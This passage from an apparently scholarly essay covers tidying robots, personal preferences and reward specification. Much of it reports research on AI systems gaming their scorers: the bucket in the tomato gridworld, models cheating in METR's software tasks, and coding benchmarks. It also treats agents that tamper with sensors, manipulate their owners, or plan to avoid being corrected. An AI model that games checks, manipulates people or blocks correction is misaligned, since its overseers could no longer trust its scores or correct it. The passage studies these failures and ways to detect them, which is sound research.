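| Each object's average position among the training users | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| NeatNet with a neutral preference vector | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| A likely arrangement for the whole group | – | 7.4 |
| The user's own example | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| NeatNet with the user's preference vector | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The average of people's chosen positions is a sensible target where they mostly want the same thing, but it does badly where they differ, because it can fall between the places they choose. If some people put the fork to the left of the plate and others to the right, the average position is on the plate. NeatNet's preference vectors formed separate clusters for left-handed and right-handed users. In a test where the network had to put back a missing object, the average position for the fork was 15.1 cm off, compared with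 1.2 cm for NeatNet's prediction. For the plate, the average was slightly better, at 1.6 cm off compared with NeatNet's 2.0 cm.

The third row of the table shows that an arrangement meant for everybody can still be quite good. The model learned the distances that people usually leave between pairs of objects, then looked for a likely combination. This keeps the fork on one side of the plate, although it may be the wrong side for a particular user. A shared arrangement is riskier when people's preferences fall into distinct groups. When Kapelyukh and Johns copied a randomly chosen training user's arrangement of an abstract scene, test users gave it 5.88 on average. NeatNet scored 9.65 after seeing only how the test user had arranged the other abstract scene. Only eight people gave scores, so only large differences like this one mean much.

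A vote is another way to combine people's standards. Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) used one to build *Housekeep*, a benchmark in which a simulated robot has to tidy a house without being told which objects are out of place. They showed 372 people, recruited online, objects paired with rooms. For every surface in the room, people said whether the object would be there in a tidy house, in an untidy one, or in neither. Ten people judged each pair, and a surface counts as a correct place for the object if more than half of them said it would be there in a tidy house.

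Kant and colleagues found only "fair to moderate" agreement between people for about 90 per cent of the data, even after dropping the two of every ten answers that agreed least with the rest. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was higher for tools and stationery, which tend to have a fixed place, than for fruit, medicines and packaged food.

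The vote therefore sets a target that many people would reject. A simulated robot with a perfect map and full knowledge of the votes puts every object in a correct place, yet on average only about 65 per cent of the raters agree with a placement. A better robot could not reduce this disagreement, because the raters disagree with the places that the vote counts as correct. The benchmark's actual robot, which used a language model to judge where things belong, placed only 30 per cent of objects correctly when it had trained on their categories and 23 per cent when it had not. It tidied the whole house in about 1 per cent of trials.

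Voting on one object at a time can also produce an arrangement that nobody wants. Suppose three people share a kitchen counter. One wants only the kettle on it, another only the toaster, and the third only the radio. Each object gets two votes out of three for the cupboard, so the robot clears the counter.

### Inferring a rule from examples

A robot that serves one person doesn't need votes or averages, but it has to work out that person's standard from a few examples. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) used a language model to do this. In one case, the user puts yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. The model summarises this as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then applies it to new clothes.

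On 96 written scenarios, the model placed 91.2 per cent of new objects correctly when it first wrote down a rule based on examples. It placed 78.5 per cent correctly when it used the examples without writing down a rule, and 45.6 per cent when it had no examples and relied on common sense. A real robot using such rules put away 85.0 per cent of objects correctly in 240 attempts across eight set-ups. The robot's errors came from failing to locate, recognise or handle objects. The language model always chose the right container when it was given the right category.

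These results depend on the assumption that a person's examples determine a single rule. Wu and colleagues built the scenarios around sorting criteria, such as separating clothes from toys or metal from plastic, so there was a rule to find. They also asked 40 people to compare the model's placements with those of a rival method. People preferred the model's placements in 46.9 per cent of comparisons and the rival's in 19.1 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. However, they were judging which placements fitted the examples on the screen rather than which they would want at home.

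Examples can fit more than one rule. If the robot sees Ann's cup on the top shelf and Bob's plate on the bottom one, both "cups on top" and "Ann's things on top" fit. The two rules disagree about where to put Ann's plate. Watching somebody put that plate away would show which rule applies, provided the person consistently follows one of them.

Real people are less consistent than that. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected 432 arrangements from 72 people. Each person put away six sets of objects in the same fridge, pantry, dresser, bathroom cabinet or display shelf. For the fridge, five of these people varied their arrangements more from one occasion to the next than two invented users who followed written rules. The five real people also had more diverse preferences.

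One explanation is that people weigh several reasons at once. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, had 63 people arrange a kitchen and a living room on screen and then rate statements about their choices. The ratings supported four separate reasons: whether a place suits the object physically, how often the person uses the object, what it goes with, and where most people would expect to find it. Fashae and colleagues turned each reason into a score and had a planning program maximise the sum

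$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3 + w_4 f_4 ,$$

where the scores f describe the arrangement and the weights w describe the person. Someone who gives most weight to frequent use may want mugs beside the kettle, while someone who cares more about what other people expect may want them in a cabinet. Unlike NeatNet's preference vector, these weights are something a user can read and correct. The fourth reason also means that a personal standard can include an estimate of everyone else's.

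### How accurate predictions are now

Ramachandruni and Chernova turned their data into a benchmark called PARSEC. It removes some or all of the objects from one of a person's six arrangements, shows a program the other five, and counts how many objects the program puts back exactly where the person had them. The best program in their tests, ContextSortLM, uses a language model and lets an object have several acceptable places.

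*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) improved on it slightly with a system called APOLLO. APOLLO trains a small model on each user's past arrangements and queries a language model only when the two most likely places for an object are nearly tied.

| Program | Objects placed where the person had them |
|---|---|
| NeatNet | 28% |
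| TidyBot variant | 44% |
| ContextSortLM | 59% |
| APOLLO | 61% |

The test partly explains the older systems' low figures. NeatNet had little training data for each piece of furniture, and the TidyBot variant saw only one of the five earlier arrangements. But the best programs also get about two placements in five wrong, even though each case involves a single piece of furniture.

A prediction that fails on this benchmark may still be acceptable, since the same person might have put the object elsewhere on another day. Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore asked 108 raters to study a person's arrangements and say which predictions matched that person's preferences perfectly. Depending on the type of furniture, between 38 and 61 per cent of raters said that ContextSortLM's predictions did. Raters tolerated most variations, but they objected to irrelevant objects in places with a special purpose,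 such as the vegetable drawer. However, they were judging on behalf of a stranger, and some wrote that the stranger's preferences were unclear.

Arranging whole rooms is harder. Collin and Ayub also built a test in which each room has several pieces of furniture and the user wants some objects left out of the arrangement. APOLLO got 39 per cent of these decisions right. It chose the right place for 25 per cent of the objects that belonged in the arrangement and correctly left out 47 per cent of the others. A language model alone scored 30 and 22 per cent, so it too often placed objects that should have been left out. A language model invented the users in this test, and Collin and Ayub say the test cannot replace tests with real people.

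All these figures for 2025 and 2026 measure predictions, and no robot moved anything. They may understate what the newest language models could do, since the PARSEC tests used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Testing better models would still require data from real people. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, writes storage preferences as fixed rules such as "Upper drawer for food and drink". A robot could do well on that benchmark and still fail with someone whose habits don't fit such rules, such as a person who keeps peanut butter in two places.

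### Reading preferences from the room

A robot might be able to infer what people want from the state of a room, without separate examples. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already shaped the places they live in to suit themselves. Its algorithm looks for preferences that would explain why people left the environment as it is. In small simulated environments, the algorithm inferred both which side effects to avoid and how people wanted things organised.

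The inference is strongest where the present state took effort. An unbroken vase in a hallway full of running children is evidence that somebody has been careful. Clothes on a bedroom floor are weak evidence of what the owner wants, because they end up there without effort. To tell these cases apart, the robot needs an estimate of what the room would look like if nobody cared, which is the same default distribution that some measures of optimisation need. Without it, the robot might preserve the mess. If the cups in a shared kitchen are grouped together, Bob may have accepted Ann's system, or Ann may just have been the last to tidy.

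Collin and Ayub tested a mild version of the problem by misplacing two of the ten objects already in a room. APOLLO's accuracy fell only from 35.9 to 35.4 per cent. But it had also learned from five earlier arrangements without deliberate errors, which a robot arriving in an untidy home would not have.

How people arrange or rate things also depends on their state at the time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that systems trained on people's feedback learn a mixture of preferences, beliefs, biases and passing states. If Ann comes home exhausted and leaves her cup on the nearest shelf, a robot may wrongly infer that she prefers it there. If the robot's score depends on her judgement, it may also have an incentive to influence her.

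### One person, the group or a question

For a room that one person uses, that person's own standard is the best one to use. NeatNet's tidiness scores show how much people can gain from this when their preferences differ. But somebody has to supply examples, and a robot with few examples may mistake accidental arrangements for preferences. The method also doesn't determine whose examples count in a shared room. The obvious choice for the pharmacy robot is the person who has to find the medicines, but Ann and Bob both have to find the cups in their kitchen, so neither is the obvious choice there.

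An aggregate of many people's judgements needs no examples from the household, so a robot can use it on its first day. It also suits standards that vary little between people, such as keeping cleaning chemicals away from food. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) examines when a robot looking for lost objects should rely on general patterns and when it should adapt to the resident. Personalising the search risks learning noise where people behave alike, but can save time where they differ. The paper therefore proposes a policy that mixes the general pattern with the resident's traits, in proportions that depend on the object. A tidying robot could likewise use the aggregate to decide where plates go and the resident's own preferences to decide where forks go.

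Asking helps when the robot can't learn the answer from the group or the room. A camera can show that an object is a cup but usually not whose it is, so the robot can't compute Bob's measure until somebody tells it who owns what. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied how to get such information. Eighteen people tidied objects in a simulated home under three conditions: they taught the robot on their own initiative, it asked questions while they tidied, or it asked afterwards. When the robot asked, people found it easier to keep track of what it still had to learn. Eleven of the 18 ranked questions during tidying first, because they could answer with the object in front of them, but others felt interrupted. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions.

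A robot also has to recognise when to ask. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), the instructions for a simulated household robot require it to ask a question whenever a task involves subjective preferences, and list words such as "favorite", "best" and "my" as signs. "Tidy the kitchen" depends on somebody's preferences just as much, but contains none of these words. The instructions also require a question when a task is unclear, but the robot still has to notice that "tidy" is unclear.

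Asking Ann and Bob separately would not settle their disagreement. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes that a robot should collect people's reasons along with their preferences, check for conflicts, and choose the option that the arguments support best. If Bob wants separate shelves because of an allergy, and Ann just likes the look of matching cups, his reason could break a tie that the average of 0.5 bits leaves unresolved. Somebody still has to decide how much each reason counts. There is little evidence yet on how well robots would handle such disputes over tidying. NeatNet, TidyBot and the programs tested on PARSEC all serve one user at a time, and Collin and Ayub leave shared homes to future work.

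As with the partitions of the four-ball box, the robot can act where people's standards agree and ask only where they conflict. On Ann and Bob's shelves, it has to compare the final arrangements to notice the conflict, because the first exchange makes neither figure worse.

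## Keeping the AI from changing the measurement instead of the world

Once Ann and Bob agree on how their shelves should look, a robot can satisfy them by moving the cups, but it could also do so by changing what they see or what they want. When a quantity is defined relative to an observer, a machine that can affect the observer can change that quantity without improving anything.

### Three ways to change a reading

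Suppose a robot is meant to lower a bedroom's untidiness score. A program computes the score from camera images, and the owner corrects the program when she disagrees with it. The robot can lower the score without tidying. It can change what the camera sees by spreading a sheet over the clothes, or tamper with the camera or program by turning the lens to the wall or editing the code. It can also change the owner's standards by persuading her that clothes belong on the floor, so that her corrections lower the score. Throwing the clothes into the corridor is a different failure, because the bedroom's score is then accurate.

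*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides such behaviour by what the agent changes. In *input tampering*, the agent breaks the link between the world and the information that reaches the scorer, as the sheet and the turned lens do. In *reward function tampering*, it changes the scorer, either directly or through the feedback that trains it. Exploiting a badly chosen but intact scorer is neither kind of tampering.

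A robot changes what its camera sees whenever it turns its head, so Everitt and colleagues count such a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range that the designer meant to allow. Until the designer states that range, nobody can say whether a robot that faces the wall is tampering.

### Closed eyes and a bucket

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and could get the full reward by closing its eyes. Rewarding the robot for each mess it cleans up would give it a reason to make more messes. Rewarding it for the amount of bleach it uses, because cleaning normally takes bleach, would give it a reason to pour bleach down the drain. Capping the reward doesn't remove the incentive to close its eyes, since a robot that sees nothing gets the same reward as one in a clean office.

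An objective that measures uncertainty correctly would not reward a robot for covering its camera. Covering the lens can leave all 18 bits of uncertainty about the six garments on the bedroom floor, which a clear view would remove. But the robot could tape a photograph of a tidy room over the lens, and a program that treated the photograph as a view of the real room would report zero bits.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. One cell holds a bucket, and an agent that steps into it sees every plant as watered. A separate *performance function*, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that really are watered. If the agent stays in the bucket, its reward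 stays at the maximum while the plants dry out. About half of the plants that were wet when it arrived will be dry after 23 steps, and about 95 per cent after 100 steps, the length of an episode.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps each, and both learned to alter what they saw instead of watering the plants. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a later variant with a sprinkler in place of the bucket. In that variant, a simple starting policy scored 5.86 on the true measure, while an agent rewarded for how well watered the plants looked scored 2.35.

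Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the test is unfair because the agent has no way to know that the bucket isn't a clever device that waters all the plants at once. They reply that they made the reward incomplete on purpose, because designers of real systems will also leave things out. The objection still shows that a specifier must add evidence about the plants themselves, since the reward is the same for a bucket and for a real sprinkler system.

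In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of these grids to language models without training the models on the task. The maxima in the table are approximate.

| Model | Reward for plants that looked watered | Hidden score for plants that were watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
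| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Maximum | 55 | 15 |

The gaps are consistent with some models using the bucket, though none came close to the reward for staying in it. The prompts also didn't state the task. They gave only the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves. Çağatan and Zhao doubt that this explains the failures. They tested it in another grid, a boat race, by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, out of about 45. That closes more than half of the shortfall, so an unclear task explains more of the failure there than their conclusion suggests. They also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward in four of the other grids, which widened the gap between visible and hidden scores.

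### Current models and their scorers

Released models also get good scores without doing the work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model often exploited flaws in the test environment or used strategies the task had ruled out. METR detected such cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

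| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The same runs give figures that differ by a factor of more than twenty, depending on which runs count as alike. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Its usual rule measures what the model achieves without cheating, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. METR also says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

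Other tests find very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploits in 13.9 per cent of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and in none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), nearly every model tried to obtain the answers to programming problems instead of solving them, mostly on the hardest problems. That study, which did not include GPT or Qwen models, attributes the behaviour to earlier training in environments that leaked answers, and finds that it persists after the leak is closed.

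*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) helps explain the spread. It planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's tendency to exploit them in one setting did not predict its tendency to do so in another. The absence of exploits on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will not exploit a different scorer. Training seems to matter too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports an exploit rate of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, which was produced from it by further reinforcement learning. The survey calls this comparison only suggestive because it covers one family of models and one set of tasks.

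Much of this behaviour is not tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because a model that finds the expected answer does not change the scorer. But the developer has a similar problem, because the score no longer indicates whether the model can do the task.

### Whose standard counts, and when

Everitt and colleagues compare designs on a grid where a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program that calculates the reward mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the program if the robot passes by. The robot can also step on switches that change the value of rocks or diamonds. The robot's best plan depends on which standard it uses to judge future states.

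| Standard for judging future states | Best plan |
|---|---|
| The program as it will be when each reward arrives | Make rocks and diamonds both count in its favour, then collect both |
| The program as it is now, knowing that later actions will follow any changed version | Avoid the user and collect rocks |
| The program as it is now, on the assumption that later actions will follow it too | Neither avoid the user nor touch the switches, and end up collecting diamonds |
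| The user's real wishes, which the robot must infer | Visit the user at once, then collect diamonds |
| The program as it would have become if the robot had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collect diamonds |

These are deductions about ideal planners, not results from training. They assume, among other things, that the program affects the world only through the robot's actions. If other agents could read the program, the robot might have a reason to change its objective in order to look cooperative.

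One way to fix an objective is to define it in terms of the observer as she was when it was written. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests a version of this, in which designers train a reward function in advance and then freeze it. The robot gains nothing by changing its owner's mind, because her new opinion doesn't affect the score. But any mistake in the frozen standard is never corrected, so a robot with the rock-favouring program would collect rocks indefinitely.

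Using the observer as she is now can allow corrections, but this depends on how the robot treats future changes to the program, as the first three rows of the table show. If the robot maximises whatever the program will say later, it gains by changing the program. If it judges plans by today's program but foresees that a correction will redirect its own later actions, it gains by preventing the correction, which makes today's observer permanent. Ignoring the effect of future corrections removes both incentives but makes the robot shortsighted. It may spend the morning pushing rocks into the goal area and the afternoon pushing them out again, although it could have predicted that the user would correct it at noon. It also has no reason to protect the program from accidental damage.

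Another option is to have the observer judge plans before the robot carries them out, so that a plan to deceive her later must first pass her review. *MONA* (2025) applies this idea during training. The agent maximises only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. It has no reason to prepare a deception that would increase its reward only at a later step, unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

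If approval arrives during or after an action, the action could corrupt the feedback and win approval for itself. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) addresses this by having the agent take one action and request feedback on another, sampled separately. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, the undeserved approval goes to the other action.

Judging plans fails when the observer misunderstands one. For example, if the robot proposes moving the bedroom camera to get a wider view, the owner might agree without noticing that the new position hides the floor behind the bed and so spoils the measure. *MONA* accepts that such single-step exploits remain, but argues that they are easier to deal with than multi-step ones.

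Finally, the specifier can define the objective in terms of a variable in the world and treat the observer's reading as evidence about that variable. The tomato robot's reward would then depend on whether the plants are wet rather than on whether they look wet. Everitt and colleagues examine a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. If the agent knows what the bucket does, it also knows that the plants are still drying, so its reward falls.

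This works only if the scorer can interpret the agent's beliefs, since otherwise the agent can raise its score through beliefs that the scorer misreads. The agent's observations must also reveal the truth at least sometimes. If no possible observation shows whether there is mould behind the wardrobe, training the agent to predict its observations gives it no reason to represent the mould.

Tidiness depends on somebody's partition, so the robot can treat the owner's wishes as the hidden variable, as in the fourth row of the table. The robot never observes those wishes directly, so the designer has to specify how they lead to what the owner says and does. If the designer assumes that the owner's first instructions express her real wishes and that later ones are mistakes, the robot will ignore a sincere correction.

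### Manipulation and changes of mind

A fixed past standard blocks manipulation because nothing that happens to the observer afterwards can affect the score. It blocks legitimate changes for the same reason. Suppose Ann gives sorted cups 10 points and jumbled cups 0 in January. The robot loses 3 points for the effort of sorting the cups, but only 1 for the effort of persuading Ann to give jumbled cups 10 points.

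| Plan | By Ann's January standard | By Ann's standard afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the cups | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Persuade Ann to like the jumble | 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The robot scores higher by sorting under the January standard and by persuasion under the later one. Suppose Ann injures her shoulder in March and wants the cups on a lower shelf. Under the January standard, the top shelf gets full marks, so the robot puts the cups back out of her reach.

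In both cases Ann's standard has changed since January, and a rule that uses only the date treats persuasion and injury the same way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models such situations with a family of reward functions, each representing a standard the person might hold. The same change in the world can have different values under different functions. The paper's argument that common training methods may encourage questionable influence is based on this formal model. Everitt and colleagues mention a possible real case, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to obtain more "likes".

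The injury and the persuasion differ in what caused the change. The last design in the table of rocks and diamonds uses this difference by having the robot predict what the standard would have become under a harmless policy. Ann would have hurt her shoulder anyway, so her new wish counts, but an opinion the robot talked her into does not. However, the robot might leave the cups on an open rack one evening, and Ann might discover that she prefers them there. If the harmless policy would never have used the rack, the robot ignores her real change of mind.

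So whoever specifies the objective has to say which kinds of influence are acceptable. Showing Ann an alternative might be acceptable, but hiding her favourite cup until she stops asking for it would not be. Everitt and colleagues also suggest a safeguard in case the robot starts to disregard genuine corrections. People keep the power to replace the process by which the robot learns their wishes, and the robot plans as though they will never use that power, so it has no reason to resist the replacement.

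### Measuring when a proxy stops working

All of these designs still need a good standard. A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for what somebody wants, and optimisation can ruin a proxy even if nobody tampers with it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of outcomes in the opposite order from the true goal. Suppose a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Then the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

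Laidlaw and colleagues consider this too strict to be useful, since nearly every proxy fails it. They start with a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving, such as how people normally drive. A proxy is acceptable at the start if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under this policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

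In one traffic simulation, the true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in normal driving. But an agent that controls a few cars can raise the average by blocking the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while other drivers wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal the problem.

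They also prove a lower bound on the true gain. Let G be an agent's improvement over the base policy, in units of the standard deviation of each reward under that policy. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here χ² measures how far the agent's situations and actions have moved from those under the base policy. To calculate it, one divides how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the agent by how often it occurs under the base policy, subtracts 1, and averages over the agent's behaviour. An agent that spends all its time on combinations that made up a fifth of the base policy's total, in the same proportions as before, has a χ² of 4, or 9 if they made up a tenth.

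With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the first agent's true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375. For the second agent, the bound is (1.5 − 1.8)/0.8 = −0.375, so the same proxy gain does not guarantee an improvement. If the base policy never entered the tomato grid's sprinkler, the bound guarantees nothing for an agent that does. It also guarantees nothing for an agent that waters plants in a harmless new way.

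Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on proxies with a penalty for a high χ². Higher true rewards are better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

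The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks, though in the pandemic task it captured little of the possible improvement. In the insulin task, a more common penalty, which compares only the actions the agent chooses in each situation, did no better than the base policy. Slightly smaller doses change each action only a little, but together they lead to very different glucose levels. The table shows the best penalty strength for each task, and someone without access to the true reward could not have chosen it as reliably.

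### Checks before optimising hard

A specifier therefore needs an independent measure of success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends logging the real task measures separately from the training reward. For the bedroom, someone could inspect the floor on random days or weigh the laundry basket. These checks should fail for different reasons from the camera, since a second camera on the same wall would record the same sheet. They should also stay out of the reward, because a measure that the agent has trained on can no longer serve as an independent check. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes combining several rewards to make hacking harder, but warns that some bad behaviour may score well on all of them.

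Before training, the specifier can record the base policy's scores on the proxy and the held-back measure, and how closely the two agree. The specifier then trains the agent in stages and repeats the comparison after each one. If the proxy keeps rising while the held-back measure stalls, the specifier should stop and look at what the agent is doing, even if the result is still better than the base policy's. It also helps to look for situations that rarely arose before training, because the original correlation gives little information about them.

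A specifier can also plant a loophole and watch whether the agent uses it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls this a *trip wire*, and notes that a capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it while exploiting something less obvious. When an exploit turns up, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends closing the loophole and testing whether the behaviour continues. It also recommends reporting the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the scoring code, and the rule for counting a run as an exploit. METR's three figures for one model show how much the results can depend on that rule.

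When testers detect fewer exploits, the model may have stopped exploiting the scorer, or it may have become better at avoiding detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such signs. METR thinks telling the two explanations apart takes deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testers don't get in an ordinary evaluation before release.

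## Keeping the quantity defined when the AI's model of the world changes

Learning can change a robot's score even if the robot never tampers with the score. Every partition is defined in the terms of some model. "Two balls on the left", for example, assumes a model with balls and a left half. If the robot adopts a better model that describes the box in other terms, somebody has to decide which of the new microstates belong to each old macrostate.

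De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an *ontological crisis*. An *ontology* is the set of states and entities that a model contains. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't contain atoms, the goal no longer determines which states the agent should bring about.

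A goal defined on sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the region, not the signal, and an agent might manipulate the signal, as the tomato-watering agent did with its bucket.

### Souls and particles

The physicist Max Tegmark drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same problem in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He argues that an AI pursuing almost any goal has reason both to improve its model of the world and to keep its goal, and that these two aims conflict. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance. Later it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and concludes that there are no souls. The instruction then gives it no reason to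 prefer one future to another. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. Physically, every outcome is an arrangement of particles. Leaving quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined final goal would specify how all the particles should be arranged at the end of time, and physics may not even supply an end of time.
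2. Words such as "comfortable", "good" and "meaningful" express preferences that evolution gave to human beings. Nothing guarantees that a more intelligent system could define them rigorously.
3. Some functions of the arrangement do seem rigorously definable. Tegmark lists entropy, the share of matter in the form of a particular organism, the universe's computing capacity, the AI's ability to predict the future, the amount of consciousness (on one theory of what consciousness is) and *causal entropy*, a proxy for future opportunities.
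4. Among the goals that people can currently program, only those stated purely in physical quantities are therefore guaranteed to stay well defined as the AI becomes more intelligent.
5. Nobody has shown that any of these goals is desirable. Maximum entropy would mean a uniform, unchanging universe, and maximum consciousness might favour ten billion people in agony over nine billion happy ones.
6. Human beings don't appear to be the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with such a goal could probably do better by eliminating them.

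Step 4 is doubtful even for entropy. Tegmark means coarse-grained entropy, which requires a partition of the possible states, and a complete list of particle positions and velocities doesn't contain one. The share of matter in human form has the same problem, because someone has to specify which arrangements of particles count as human.

A fixed partition doesn't keep the entropy fixed either. Suppose the robot looking after the four-ball box discovers that the left half has three compartments behind a panel, while the right half has only one. Each ball now has four possible places instead of two. The macrostates are still the five possible counts of balls on the left, but most of them now contain more microstates.

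| Balls on the left | Old model: microstates | Old entropy, in bits | New model: microstates | New entropy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 3.585 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.585 | 54 | 5.755 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 108 | 6.755 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 81 | 6.340 |

Starting from two-and-two, moving one ball to the left lowers the entropy by 0.585 bits in the old model and raises it by 1 bit in the new one. "All left" and "all right" tied for the best score in the old model, but only "all right" scores zero in the new one. The word "entropy" alone doesn't determine which model's figures the robot should use. If the specifier wanted to predict what happens when someone shakes the box, the robot should recount the arrangements under the new model. If she wanted the balls gathered on one side, it should keep the old figures.

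Physical concepts can also turn out to refer to nothing, as the concept of a soul did. Many eighteenth-century scientists took heat to be a fluid called caloric, and an instruction to conserve the caloric in a tank would now be undefined. Temperature survived the same change of theory because the new theory had a quantity that matched thermometer readings. Whether a goal stays defined therefore depends on what the new model contains, and stating the goal in physical terms doesn't guarantee that it will. This correction makes Tegmark's position bleaker, because he thought physical goals were the one class that had this guarantee. His fifth step doesn't depend on the guarantee and still stands.

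### Translating a utility function

De Blanc proposed a mechanical way to carry a goal from an old model to a new one. Both models have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. The matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and the matrix A holds the probabilities of the readings in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

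The method looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If U is the old utility function, a new state is worth the average of U over that distribution. To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map back from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Each model should then be able to stand in for the other. One translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. The maps should minimise the total mismatch in both directions:

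$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1}).$$

D is the relative entropy, added up over the columns of each matrix. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which the sizes of the matrices rule out. This version follows the paper's text.)

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The program searched from random starting points and reached several different local optima. The best map from ten runs was:

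| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. But this is an easy case, because the sensor identifies the right end in both models.

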